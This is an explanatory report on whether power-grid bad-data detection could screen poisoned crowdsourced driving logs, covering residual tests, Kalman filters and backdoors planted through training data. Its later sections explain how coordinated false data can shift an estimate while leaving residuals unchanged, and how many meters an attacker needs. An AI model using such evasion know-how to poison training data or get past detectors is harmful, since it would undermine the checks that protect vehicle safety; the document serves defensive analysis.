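# Bad-data detection as a defence against poisoned crowdsourced driving data

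## Crowdsourced driving data and the proposal to screen it

Bad-data detection finds faulty measurements by checking them against one another and against a physical model. Power companies rely on software that does this to find the few voltage and power-flow readings that do not fit with the rest. Traffic centres do much the same with readings from the detectors that count cars on motorways.

Developers of self-driving cars seem to have a similar problem. They train their software partly on recordings that strangers upload from their own vehicles, and someone could tamper with those recordings to change how the software drives. The tests that catch a broken voltage meter might also catch a doctored recording before it reaches the training set.

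### What a driving log contains

A driving log is the record that one vehicle uploads from a trip. The simplest logs list only positions and times from a phone. Richer logs add speed, video, the driver's use of the controls, and readings from inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation). The *comma.ai driving dataset* (2018), an early public release from a company that makes driver-assistance devices, contains richer logs that combine road video with measurements of the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle, GPS coordinates and gyroscope angles. The measurements share a timeline of 100 readings a second.

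These channels can be checked against each other only because they overlap. One can get a car's speed from the speedometer, from the change in GPS position, from adding up the accelerometer readings, or from how fast the lane markings move through the camera image. If the four values disagree, at least one is wrong.

Much of that overlap can disappear before a log reaches the people who train on it. The more recent *comma 1M* consists of one-minute segments from comma devices in users' own cars, each with road video and a file of estimated locations. comma.ai computed these estimates afterwards by fusing raw satellite positioning, accelerometer and gyroscope data, constraints on how a vehicle can move, and visual features tracked through the video. The fused estimate is better than raw GPS for training but probably worse for checking, because the listed files include no separate raw readings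 that users could compare to see how well the sensors agreed.

### One GPS trace, two uses

Suppose a commuter's phone reports its position every second as the car slows from 100 km/h to 20 km/h on a motorway. The car is a probe vehicle, an ordinary vehicle or phone whose reported position and speed help estimate traffic. A traffic service matches the points to a stretch of road, averages them with reports from other phones, perhaps adds data from a roadside detector, and concludes that traffic there is dense and slow. This is state estimation, which means inferring a quantity nobody measures directly, such as traffic density or the voltage at some point in a power grid, from noisy measurements and a model. Navigation apps then send a few drivers another way. Ten minutes later, newer reports have replaced the commuter's points in the calculation.

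The same trace, with its video attached, may also go into a training set of perhaps millions of examples. Engineers use the set to fit a learned driving model, which predicts traffic or drives a vehicle using parameters derived from driving logs. Roughly, the model learns how drivers slow down in response to what the road ahead looks like. The trace's effect stays in the parameters until the developer retrains without it, rather than being overwritten by a new report ten minutes later. Because developers keep logs longer than models, the trace may well be used to train the next model too.

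Wang, Wang and Ban make the same distinction between offline training and real-time decisions in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*. A false report in a traffic estimate does its harm at once and is then diluted by the next batch of honest reports, but a false log in a training set may have no visible effect for years. A traffic service has only seconds to accept or drop a report, while a developer can hold a log for weeks and run slow, expensive checks on it. That extra time is an argument for screening, which here means deciding before training which driving logs to accept, inspect or reject.

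### Who supplies the data

A contributor is any person, device or company that supplies driving logs. Contributors to *comma 1M* use comma.ai's devices for driver assistance, and the logs are a by-product. The segments come from four generations of hardware, so their resolution and field of view vary. comma.ai doesn't publish the dataset's total size, and the only indication of it is the "1M" in the name.

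NATIX, a network founded in Hamburg, rewards contributors for uploading driving footage. Its VX360 device plugs into a Tesla and exports video from the car's built-in cameras. Under the rules in NATIX's *Drive, Collect, and Upload VX360 Clips to Earn Points*, a clip earns points if it was recorded between 05:00 and 22:00 while the car was moving at 2 to 80 km/h. Contributors receive a monthly reward in the network's own crypto token, based on their points. NATIX takes up to 48 hours to check each clip for quality, freshness and authenticity before crediting the points. It also collects GPS coordinates, timestamps and device identifiers with the video, according to its *Public Privacy Notice* (2025), which lists fraud prevention among the reasons for processing them.

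NATIX's *Progress Update* (2026) for March reported that the network had over 270,000 registered drivers, 251 million kilometres of road and 153,000 hours of multi-camera footage. The drivers and kilometres belong to Drive&, a phone app that has since closed. The April *Progress Update* (2026) announced that earnings on the app would end from 1 May and that it would shut down on 1 July. (Autoware's *NATIX*, a partner's profile of the company, still lists the app.) The hours of footage are the figure that matters for training, and they have grown quickly. GamesBeat's *Valeo and Natix partner on open-source multi-camera AI model* reported an earlier count of 100,000 hours, gathered in seven months.

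This footage goes directly into driving models. According to NATIX, the Autoware Foundation, which maintains a widely used open-source self-driving system, plans to use it to train an end-to-end model (a single network that turns camera images into driving actions), to build world models (learned simulators of traffic), and to validate the finished system. A bad batch from one supplier could therefore end up in the training, simulation and validation data, and validation would then be a poor way to detect it.

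Nexar collects video from connected dashcams. In April, Nexar (2026) released a model, trained on two million recorded events, that predicts road incidents. Published figures for how much video the company collects differ. Nauto (2026), a fleet-safety company that agreed in July to merge with Nexar, puts Nexar's intake at more than 100 million miles a month across more than 50 countries and projects 300 million miles a month for the merged company. An older Nexar page, *An AI Platform for the Real-World*, claims over 200 million miles and 59 million videos a month. Neither source explains the difference, and the later, lower figure is safer to use.

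The *ROVR Open Dataset*, from a smaller network called ROVR Network, offers camera and lidar recordings (lidar measures distance with laser light) and cites over 20 million kilometres of driving. Nexar's old video count may have been too high, but it works out at about 23 videos a second, day and night, which is still far more than any staff of reviewers could watch. Any screening therefore has to be mostly automatic, with people looking only at what the software sets aside.

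### Bad data, false data injection, poisoning and backdoors

Bad data are measurements that are unintentionally wrong because of a fault or an accident. For example, a phone among tall buildings can pick up reflected satellite signals and report a position one street over.

False data injection means deliberately altering measurements to distort an estimate that is in use. For example, someone reports a queue of slow cars on an empty road, and navigation apps send real traffic elsewhere. The reported cars are Sybil vehicles, which exist only in the reports. Wang and colleagues include such false jams among the attacks they survey.

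In data poisoning, an attacker alters, adds or stages data to change what a model learns from it. For example, an attacker might upload logs of cars rolling through stop signs, hoping to make the trained model less inclined to stop. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which researchers attacked a vehicle's vision system by putting adversarial traffic signs into its training data.

Poisoning can leave a backdoor in the model, which is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen situation, called the trigger, occurs. For example, a car might drive normally for months and brake hard only when it is behind a van with a particular marking. Ordinary test drives would not reveal the backdoor unless such a van happened to appear.

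Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Wang and colleagues use "data poisoning" for attacks on both training and live decisions, "with a little abuse of the terminology", but note that others reserve "false data injection" for attacks on live decisions. The narrower usage is better here because engineers built the tests for bad data, researchers then studied how well they withstood false data injection, and the proposal would use them on poisoning.

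*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight types of attack on vehicle vision, including poisoning and evasion. Unlike poisoning, evasion fools a trained model while it is in use, for instance with a patch stuck on a stop sign. The same patch becomes a poisoning attack if a contributor's dashcam films it and the clip goes into a training set.

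### How false data could get in

The contributor owns the recording device and can alter it, or somebody else can. *Drive Thru Car Hacking* (2025), a white paper on dashcam security, reports weak authentication and weak file storage in most common dashcam designs. It is mainly about the theft of private footage, so it is evidence that outsiders can access the files, but only indirect evidence that they could plant false ones.

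A second possibility is a trip that never took place. Hivemapper pays drivers for street imagery used in maps, and its *Map Data Structure and Verification* lists AI-generated imagery and replayed recordings among the frauds the network guards against. The obvious motive is money. Under NATIX's *Terms for the Campaign January 2025*, users of its now-closed phone app earned points for each kilometre and each detected object, and the company could cancel points from in-app missions for misuse.

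There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone farming rewards this way on networks that pay for driving footage, but related businesses have had similar problems. Helium Mobile, a phone carrier, paid subscribers in crypto tokens for sharing their location. CoinDesk's *Helium Mobile Cracks Down on MOBILE Token Farmers* (2023) reported a wave of suspicious accounts, after which the carrier made new subscribers wait eight days before claiming tokens. On the related Helium wireless network, owners of radio hotspots faked the locations of their equipment. A volunteer writing as H-Baguette (2022) proposed a combined "trust score" for hotspots, arguing that no single test could identify a faker. Amazon Relay, a service through which truckers book freight, permanently bans carriers for faking GPS positions. onocoy's *Fighting Fraud in the GNSS World* describes the threat of people feeding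 synthetic satellite signals into a positioning network just to collect payment.

These cases make the invented trip plausible, but they are weaker evidence about poisoning than they may appear. A reward farmer wants to be paid and does not care what any model learns. They will probably make simple, repetitive fakes, because extra effort reduces the profit. A poisoner may need only a modest number of logs and can put far more effort into each one. A network that catches reward farmers has therefore shown only that it can detect low-effort fakes.

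False data could also enter through a compromised supplier, where someone with access to the company's servers edits logs after contributors have uploaded them and the clips have passed their checks. One intruder can change logs from thousands of contributors at once, so agreement among contributors is no longer good evidence that the logs are accurate.

The last route of attack uses only accurate measurements. A real car with an untouched device drives along a real road, but someone has staged what happens in front of the camera. For example, the driver may brake for no reason whenever an accomplice's van appears, and the GPS, gyroscope and video all record this correctly. Hivemapper's *Why is location verification important?* argues that nobody can game its rewards, because earning them requires driving real roads. That requirement is a decent defence against reward farmers, but it doesn't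 stop an attacker who is willing to drive.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a production driving model poisoned through its training data. The incidents that Wang and colleagues use to introduce the threat are largely researchers' demonstrations on sensors, communication channels and prediction models. The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because a good backdoor produces no symptoms until someone uses it, and a company that found one would have few reasons to disclose it.

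### The argument for residual tests

The tests that grid operators and traffic centres use start from a measurement model, a function that gives what each sensor should read for a given state of the system. Software finds the state that best fits all the readings, then calculates each sensor's residual, the difference between its actual reading and the one that state implies. Suppose ten phones on a stretch of road report speeds between 58 and 62 km/h, a roadside detector reports 60, and an eleventh phone reports 15. The eleventh phone has a residual of roughly 45 km/h, so the software flags it. This works because there are more measurements than unknowns, so each reading can be checked against others. If the eleventh phone were the only sensor on the road, the software would have nothing to compare it with.

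The proposal treats driving logs the same way and keeps those with large residuals out of training. Written out as an argument, it runs: residual tests catch wrong measurements in power grids and in traffic, so they can catch poisoned driving logs, provided that

1. the measurements come from independent sources;
2. harmful data is inconsistent data;
3. engineers know the checking model apart from the data it checks;
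4. honest data departs from that model only by noise of known size.

All four premises are reasonable for ordinary faults in a power grid. For driving logs, each is open to doubt, depending on how the false data got in. A premise can hold for an invented trip but fail for a staged one, so there is no single yes-or-no answer for the whole proposal.

Independence means that the errors in different measurements are uncorrelated. Hivemapper's location check shows why this is useful. The company's dashcams record which Helium radio hotspots they pass. In its example, three drivers report collecting footage on Van Ness Avenue in San Francisco. Two drivers' dashcams recorded overlapping sets of hotspots, but the third's recorded none of those, so a human reviews the third driver's footage. For imagery, Hivemapper gives more weight to agreement between devices with different hardware identities and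 non-overlapping routes, and it gives every new device a low initial trust level.

All this needs several devices in the same place, and Hivemapper concedes that there may be too few on quiet roads. Payment rules can make the shortage worse. The old NATIX terms cut the points for an object if someone had recently detected the same type of object at the same spot, which suits a company buying coverage but discourages redundancy. Collusion is a harder problem. a16z crypto's *Manipulated signals in DePIN protocols*, written by researchers at the venture capital firm, summarises a theorem about such networks. According to the theorem, no reward scheme can reliably elicit the truth when participants can collude or one can pose as several, unless a much stronger condition holds on who can vouch for whom. The theorem concerns payments rather than residual tests, but those tests face the same colluding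 contributors. One possible remedy is a trusted sensor, whose readings the attacker is assumed unable to alter, such as a detector that the road authority owns and guards.

The staged drive undermines the second premise. In a power grid, harmful data and inconsistent data are nearly the same, since a stuck meter misleads the operator by reporting values that conflict with the rest of the network. In training, the harm depends on what the model learns from the data. A driving log can obey every law of motion and still teach a car to brake at the wrong moment, while a log whose GPS is off by 30 metres may fail every test and do the model no harm.

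The third premise holds in a power grid because the model comes from circuit laws and a wiring diagram, both of which the operator had before any readings arrived. Some limits on driving are also known independently of the logs; for example, a car cannot jump 200 metres in a second. But no such prior model exists for how people merge, yield or hesitate, so developers learn this from driving logs, quite possibly the same ones that need checking.

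Bad-data detection also needs a threshold for how large a residual must be before it counts as suspicious. A meter has a stated accuracy, so an engineer can set a threshold that a meter working correctly will rarely cross. No such specification exists for drivers, who swerve around dogs, reverse out of blocked streets and stop because a passenger feels sick. Developers pay for footage of these events. In NATIX's account of the partnership, Autoware's managing director of product, Muhammad Zain Khawaja, praised the footage for its "long-tail edge case scenarios". A threshold strict enough to exclude every strange log would also discard much of the data the developer was paying for.

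## How a residual test finds a faulty sensor

Power engineers have been checking meters against one another since the early 1970s. *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I* (Schweppe and Wildes, 1970) described an algorithm that estimates the voltage at every junction of a grid from redundant meter readings. *Bad Data Analysis for Power System State Estimation* (Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues, 1975) then compared ways of using that estimate to find faulty meters.

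Two of the tests they compared are still in everyday use. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, call the chi-square test the most widely deployed detector. It raises an alarm when the readings as a whole fit badly. The largest normalised residual test is the most popular method in practice for finding which meter is at fault, according to Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi (2022) in *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data*.

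### Fitting a state to the readings

Suppose three sources report the speed on a stretch of road in the same minute. A loop detector (a wire coil under the road surface that senses passing cars) reports 60 km/h, probe vehicle A reports 61 and probe vehicle B reports 75. The error in each source's uncorrupted readings has a standard deviation of 2 km/h, so about two-thirds of those readings fall within 2 km/h of the true speed.

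The tests start from the equation

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the state (the n unknown quantities), h is the measurement model and e is the list of measurement errors. On the road m is 3, n is 1, and h is trivial because every source should read x. In a power grid, x holds the size and phase angle of the voltage at each junction, and h comes from circuit laws. The test network that Handschin and colleagues used had 25 junctions, 49 unknowns and 115 readings. That is about 2.35 readings per unknown, slightly more than the 1.7 to 2.3 that Kekatos's *Power System State Estimation* gives as typical.

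Weighted least squares picks the state that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of sensor i. Dividing by the variance σᵢ² makes an accurate sensor count for more than a sloppy one. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the minimising state is also the one that makes the actual readings most probable. When h is linear, so that h(x) = Hx for some matrix H, there is a direct formula for the estimate:

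x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

R is the covariance matrix of the errors. Its diagonal entries are the variances, and its other entries are zero if the errors are independent. Power flows are not linear in the voltages, so grid software replaces h with a linear approximation near its current estimate, solves for a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate barely changes.

On the road, all three weights are equal, so the estimate is the plain average, 65.3 km/h. This estimate is poor because probe B raises it about 5 km/h above the speed the other two sources agree on.

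The residuals are −5.3 for the loop detector, −4.3 for probe A and +9.7 for probe B. All three look bad, although only one source is wrong, because least squares spreads each error over every residual. The residuals r are related to the measurement errors e by r = Se, where S = I − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹ is the residual sensitivity matrix. Here S has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, so an error of 15 km/h in probe B adds 10 to its own residual and subtracts 5 from each of the others.

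### Raising the alarm and naming the sensor

The chi-square test checks whether the minimised sum J(x̂) is larger than honest errors would produce. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, and its average is m − n. The value is m − n rather than m because fitting the state uses up n readings' worth of information.

The road has 3 − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, so with only honest errors J should be about 2 and would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. Here J is (5.3² + 4.3² + 9.7²)/4, or about 35.2 before rounding the residuals. Honest errors would produce a J that large about once in 43 million tries, so the software raises the alarm.

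Xiao and Weng describe the same test geometrically. The measurement model allows only certain combinations of noise-free readings, and J is the squared distance from the actual readings to the nearest allowed combination, measured in the sensors' standard deviations. For the three speed sources, all three readings must be equal, as in (60, 60, 60) or (65, 65, 65), so the allowed combinations form a straight line in three-dimensional space. The point (60, 61, 75) is about six standard deviations from that line.

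To find the culprit, the software divides each residual by the spread it would have if nothing were wrong:

rᵢᴺ = |rᵢ| / √Ωᵢᵢ, where Ω = SR

For each road source √Ωᵢᵢ is 2 × √(2/3), or 1.63 km/h. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues use the customary threshold of 3.

| Source | Reading (km/h) | Residual (km/h) | Normalised residual | Normalised residual after removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detector | 60 | −5.3 | 3.3 | 0.35 |
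| Probe A | 61 | −4.3 | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| Probe B | 75 | +9.7 | 5.9 | – |

The loop detector also crosses the threshold, although it isn't faulty, so the software removes only the reading with the largest normalised residual, fits the state again, and repeats both steps until nothing crosses the threshold. Removing probe B lowers the estimate to 60.5 km/h and J to 0.125, below the threshold of 3.84 for the one remaining degree of freedom. The loop detector no longer crosses the residual threshold, so the software stops.

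*PSSE Redux* (2017), a review of grid state estimation, shows that removing a reading lowers J by exactly the square of that reading's normalised residual. Removing probe B lowers J by 5.92², or about 35, which is nearly all of its value. Picking the largest normalised residual therefore identifies the single removal that lowers J most, without a separate fit for each candidate. If just one reading is wrong and the noise in the others is negligible, its normalised residual is always at least as large as any other.

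The software can also correct a bad reading instead of removing it, by subtracting the estimated error, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) explains. Probe B's estimated error is its residual divided by its diagonal entry in S, 9.7 ÷ (2/3) = 14.5 km/h, which gives a corrected reading of 60.5, the average of the other two sources. Correction keeps the set of measurements intact, which helps when there are few to spare, but the corrected value adds no information to what the other sources provide.

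Handschin and colleagues recommended testing both the sum and the individual residuals, because each test catches some errors that the other misses. The sum test is not very sensitive to a single fault in a large network. Their 25-junction network had 66 degrees of freedom, so ordinary noise alone contributed about 66 to J, and an error in one meter had to raise J noticeably above that level. Each power meter had a standard deviation of 2 MW, and an error had to reach 20 MW, or ten standard deviations, before the sum test caught it 90% of the time. An error of that size shifted the estimated flow by about 11 MW if it was not removed. The normalised residual test usually did better on single faults in large networks, but neither test was consistently better when there were several faults at once.

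The removal cycle is not guaranteed to work when there is more than one fault, but it often does. *PSSE Redux* reports simulations on a 14-junction grid in which three readings were 20% too high. Plain least squares had an average error of 0.143 in the estimated state, and the removal cycle cut this to 0.041. An ideal estimator, told in advance which readings to ignore, had an error of 0.037. When there were no bad readings, the cycle did slightly worse than plain least squares (0.0286 against 0.0278), presumably because it sometimes removed good ones.

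### Honest faults that the tests miss

A reading is critical if the state cannot be worked out without it. Suppose the next stretch of road has one phone on it and no detector. The best-fitting speed is whatever the phone reports, so the residual is zero whether the phone is right or off by 50 km/h. The normalised residual is zero divided by zero. Kekatos writes that such a reading cannot be cross-validated.

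With two sources, the software can detect that something is wrong but cannot tell which source to drop. If a loop detector reports 60 and a phone reports 75, the estimate is 67.5 and both normalised residuals are 5.3. *PSSE Redux* gives a general rule, ignoring noise. Let D be the smallest number of readings that must change when the state changes. Software can then detect up to D − 1 wrong readings, but can identify them only if there are no more than (D − 1)/2, rounded down. When every source measures the same speed, D is the number of sources, so it takes three sources to identify one bad one and five to identify two.

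Handschin and colleagues found that a bad reading affects only nearby residuals, and concluded that redundancy near the fault matters more than the overall ratio of readings to unknowns. Heavy coverage of motorways therefore cannot make up for a shortage of devices on quiet roads.

Leverage points are a milder form of the same problem. They are readings that influence the fit so strongly that it stays close to them even when they are wrong. Suppose an engineer assumes that speed changes steadily along a road and fits a straight line to readings from detectors at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. The first three detectors are too close together to determine the slope well, so the line passes close to the reading at kilometre 10. If that reading is 15 km/h too high, its residual grows by less than 0.4 km/h and its normalised residual by only about 1.2, but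 the estimated speed there is wrong by almost 15 km/h. The detector's error would have to be about 39 km/h for its normalised residual to reach 3 on average, compared with 7 km/h for the detector at kilometre 2.

The largest normalised residual test can miss large errors in leverage measurements, though it does detect a big enough error unless the reading is fully critical. *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says the test cannot detect bad data in these measurements. The review *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (2023) attributes leverage points in grids to the layout of the network, unusual line parameters and giving one measurement a very large weight. A driving log from a rare place or in rare weather is probably in a similar position, because few comparable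 logs constrain the fit.

The third weakness is that the test can miss several faults that agree with one another. Such faults can occur without bad intent. Handschin and colleagues mention a switchyard whose readings all travel over one communication channel, and several power meters that share a transformer. A firmware bug could similarly cause matching errors in every dashcam of one model.

Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues show how the test can fail, using seven points that should lie on a straight line. Five do, but the last two are far too low. These two pull the fitted line down so much that the fifth point, which is correct, has the largest normalised residual (24.4, against 16.9 and 14.6 for the bad points), so the test removes it. They also give an example of a three-junction grid in which two meters at the same junction read too high by the same amount. The flows there still add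 up as circuit laws require, and the test flags an accurate meter at the far end of one of the lines. They cite an earlier analysis in which the test flagged a third, accurate meter for about 10% of all possible pairs of errors in two such meters.

Handschin and colleagues' remedy is to delete each suspect reading in turn and see how large the other normalised residuals become. In the three-junction grid, deleting one of the two faulty readings raises the other's normalised residual from 5.6 to 7.7. This is the highest value that any deletion produces, so it identifies the other reading as faulty. For this method, they assumed that faults interact in pairs at most. They expected that some cases involving larger groups would always need a nearly exhaustive search. In a published discussion of their paper, three engineers from the Electricity Commission of New South Wales suggested that the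 system operator, once alerted, was perhaps the most competent identifier of bad data. The engineers would have accepted software that reliably alerted the operator to bad data and gave its rough location.

### Checking a reading against a forecast

Everything so far uses readings from a single moment. Static estimation starts afresh with each scan of the meters and ignores the previous estimate, as Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Dynamic State-Input Estimation for Power Networks of Microgrids*, point out. A Kalman filter carries the estimate forward instead. At each step it does the following:

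1. It forecasts the new state from the last estimate, x⁻ = Ax̂, where the matrix A describes how the state normally evolves. It also forecasts its own uncertainty, F⁻ = AFAᵀ + Q, where F is the covariance of the last estimate and Q allows for changes that A does not capture.
2. It subtracts the forecast readings from the real ones. The difference is the innovation, ν = z − Hx⁻, and its covariance should be C = HF⁻Hᵀ + R.
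3. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the new readings, x̂ = x⁻ + Kν, where the gain K is larger when the forecast is uncertain and the sensors are good.

Here the test uses the innovation, ν, instead of the residual. The software computes νᵀC⁻¹ν and compares it with a chi-square threshold, this time with m degrees of freedom, because the forecast was fixed before the new readings arrived.

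Suppose that, on the earlier road with one phone, the true speed typically changes by 3 km/h from one minute to the next (as a standard deviation), and the phone's own error is still 2 km/h. After a few minutes the filter settles, and the innovations should have a standard deviation of 4 km/h. If the forecast is 61 km/h and the phone reports 75 km/h, the innovation is 14 km/h, or 3.5 standard deviations. The square of 3.5 is 12.3, well over the 5% threshold of 3.84. The static test could not have flagged this phone, because its reading was critical. In a driving log, the forecast could come from the car's earlier speed and its accelerometer. Even a lone log can therefore be checked to some extent, though only against other channels that the same contributor supplied.

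Testing many readings together can also reveal a small error that persists. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a chi-square detector that sums the test statistic over a window of time steps. If a probe always reads 5 km/h too high while other sources keep the forecast accurate, a single error is only 1.25 standard deviations and will usually pass. Over 20 readings, however, the sum averages about 51, which is above the threshold of 31.4, compared with an average of 20 for a probe without the bias.

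The window helps much less when the forecast depends mainly on the faulty sensor. Suppose the lone phone's reading drifts upwards by 1 km/h every minute. The filter adds three-quarters of each innovation to its estimate, so the average innovation settles at 1.3 km/h, a third of a standard deviation. After half an hour the reading and the estimate are both about 30 km/h too high, but the share of readings that trigger an alarm has risen only from 5% to about 6%. Summing over the whole half hour barely helps, because the average total rises from 30 to 33 and the threshold is 43.8. Handschin and colleagues had already noticed that methods that compare a meter with its own recent past seem to have trouble with one that drifts over hours or days.

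Sudden changes cause the opposite problem. If traffic really brakes from 61 to 20 km/h, an honest phone produces an innovation of ten standard deviations and looks faulty. The engineer can set the filter to allow for bigger changes, say 10 km/h a minute, but then the false reading of 75 is only 1.3 standard deviations from the forecast and passes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem in small grids with a lot of renewable generation, where voltages change quickly and forecasts become unreliable. Handschin and colleagues describe an early solution, which was to check whether nearby sensors had also jumped. If they had, the operating conditions had probably changed. This works for a traffic jam on a busy motorway, but a quiet road doesn't have enough nearby phones for the check.

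### What the tests assume about errors

The thresholds and guarantees above depend on four assumptions about the ordinary errors e:

1. They have zero mean, so each sensor is right on average.
2. They are independent from one sensor to the next.
3. Their covariance R is known.
4. Nobody chose them.

The tests cannot detect a bias that all the sensors share. If all three speed sources read 5 km/h too high, the estimate is also 5 km/h too high, and the residuals are the same as they would be without the bias.

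Partly shared errors cause almost as much trouble. Suppose the three sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all three use the same faulty map of where the road segment begins. The estimate gets worse, with its standard deviation rising from 1.2 to 1.6 km/h, but the fit looks better because the average value of J falls from 2 to 1.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, measured how much the shape and independence of the noise matter in a simulated 14-junction grid. Their detector uses the same sum J but flags values that are unusually small as well as those that are too large, and its task was to tell normal readings from ones generated by a neural network. With independent bell-shaped noise, it had an F1 score of about 0.96 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into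 one number, and 1 is perfect). Three other shapes of independent noise, including one with frequent large errors, made almost no difference, but the score fell to about 0.64 when nearby meters' errors had a correlation of 0.5. In this experiment, independence mattered far more than the bell curve. This is fairly reassuring for real grid meters, whose errors have heavier tails than the textbook bell curve, according to *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation*, but less so for phones, whose errors may be correlated because they share satellites, maps and software.

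The test becomes less reliable if the software assumes errors that are too small or too large. If the speed sources had a standard deviation of 4 km/h but the software assumed 2 km/h, 47% of honest sets of readings would fail the chi-square test, instead of 5%. If the software assumed 5 km/h, J in the original example would be 5.6, just under the threshold, and probe B would pass. Handschin and colleagues found that fitting the state and picking out the bad reading were fairly insensitive to R, but that the calculated rates of detection and false alarm could depend on it heavily.

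The last assumption does not appear in the equations, because the engineers who wrote them had no reason to doubt it. *Static state estimation in electric power systems* (Schweppe and Handschin, 1974) attributes bad data to transients and to failures of meters and communication links. In the notation of Handschin and colleagues, a fault adds a term b to the model, so that z = h(x) + e + b, and the residual becomes r = S(e + b). Some values of b do not change r. For the three speed sources, these are the values that shift every reading by the same amount. Sensors that fail separately will hardly ever produce this pattern, but a person who can alter several readings at once can produce it on purpose.

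## False data that leaves the residual unchanged

When one person makes several false readings agree, the software may remove an honest reading, or raise no alarm at all.

The earlier example had three speed sources, a loop detector and two probe vehicles, each with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. If the loop detector correctly reports 60 km/h but an attacker who controls both probes makes them report 75, the average is 70 and J is 37.5. This is far above the threshold of 5.99, so the software raises the alarm. It then compares the normalised residuals, which are 6.1 for the loop detector and 3.1 for each probe, and removes the loop detector, the only source reporting the true speed. The two remaining readings are identical, so J falls to zero and the final estimate is 75 km/h.

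Controlling most of the sources is hard in a power grid, where the operator decides how many meters there are, but easier on a network that anyone can join. Suppose the loop detector reports 60, an honest phone reports 61 and four fake (Sybil) vehicles report 75. The software first removes the loop detector, which has a normalised residual of 5.6. The phone's normalised residual then rises to 6.3, so the software removes it too, leaving only the fake vehicles' reports.

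These attacks set off an alarm, which a person might investigate. An attacker who controls all three sources can avoid setting it off. If the honest readings are 60, 61 and 62, J is 0.5. If the attacker adds 15 to each, the readings become 75, 76 and 77. The estimate rises from 61 to 76, but the residuals are still −1, 0 and +1, so J is still 0.5.

### Why the tests see no difference

The same thing can happen in any system with a linear measurement model, as Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). Let a be the list of changes the attacker makes, so that the software receives z + a instead of z. Suppose that a = Hc, where c lists how far the attacker wants to shift each unknown. The formula for the estimate then gives

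x̂ₐ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because the matrices in front of Hc multiply out to leave c. The new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The estimate moves by exactly c and the residuals do not move at all. On the road, H is a column of three ones and c is 15, so a is (15, 15, 15).

Every residual stays the same, so J and the normalised residuals do too. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would flag the altered readings only when it would also have flagged the originals. The more elaborate methods for finding several interacting faults would not help either. Liu and colleagues point out that these methods all start from the same alarm, which the altered readings do not trigger.

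Only changes of the form Hc leave every residual unchanged, because they are the only changes that the residual sensitivity matrix S maps to zero. But a change doesn't have to match this form exactly to escape detection, because the threshold allows for ordinary noise. In an extended version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) also analyse attacks that exploit this margin. If all three speed sources would read 61 km/h without tampering, an attacker who controls one probe can add just under 6 km/h to its reading without triggering the chi-square test, which moves the estimate by just under 2 km/h. An attacker who controls all three sources can move the estimate by any amount without being detected.

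The proof uses a simplified linear model of the grid. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (Du, Pierrou and colleagues, 2021) gives the nonlinear version of the condition as a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). This version is harder to meet because the required changes depend on the grid's current state as well as its wiring. Du and colleagues note that software using the nonlinear model can easily detect an attack designed for the linear one. An attack that meets the nonlinear condition also gets past the largest normalised residual test, according to *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026).

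### How many meters an attacker needs

A perfectly hidden attack on crowdsourced driving data must falsify every source. In a power grid, by contrast, an attacker can shift one part of the estimate by altering only the nearby meters, because the grid has many unknowns and each meter depends on only a few of them.

Liu and colleagues found that four well-chosen meters were enough for such an attack in each of five simulated grids with 9 to 300 junctions. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, but one of its unknowns affected only four of them. This can happen, for example, at a junction at the end of a single line, where changing the voltage angle affects only the flow readings at the line's two ends and the readings of power entering the two junctions it connects.

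The other 1,118 meters help little, as the earlier rule about D shows. D is the smallest number of readings that must change when the state changes. If D is four, the software can always detect up to three wrong readings, but it can always identify the wrong reading only when there is just one.

An attacker who cannot choose which meters to alter needs many more. With a random 30% of the meters, the chance that a hidden attack existed was about 60% in the 300-junction grid and 10% in the 118-junction grid. Success is certain only with m − n + 1 meters, which is 824 in the largest grid, because keeping the residual unchanged imposes m − n conditions, and an attacker who can adjust more readings than that can always find a nonzero change that meets them all. An attacker who wanted to shift only one particular unknown could usually do so with ten meters or fewer.

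### Staying among the possible readings

The same weakness appears in Xiao and Weng's geometric picture, where J is the squared distance from the readings to the nearest allowed combination. For the three speed sources, adding 15 to every reading moves the point parallel to the line of allowed combinations, so the distance does not change. In a real grid, the allowed combinations form a curved surface in a space with one dimension per meter, but the same argument applies. The residual measures only how far the readings are from the surface, so it cannot show whether they are at the right place on it.

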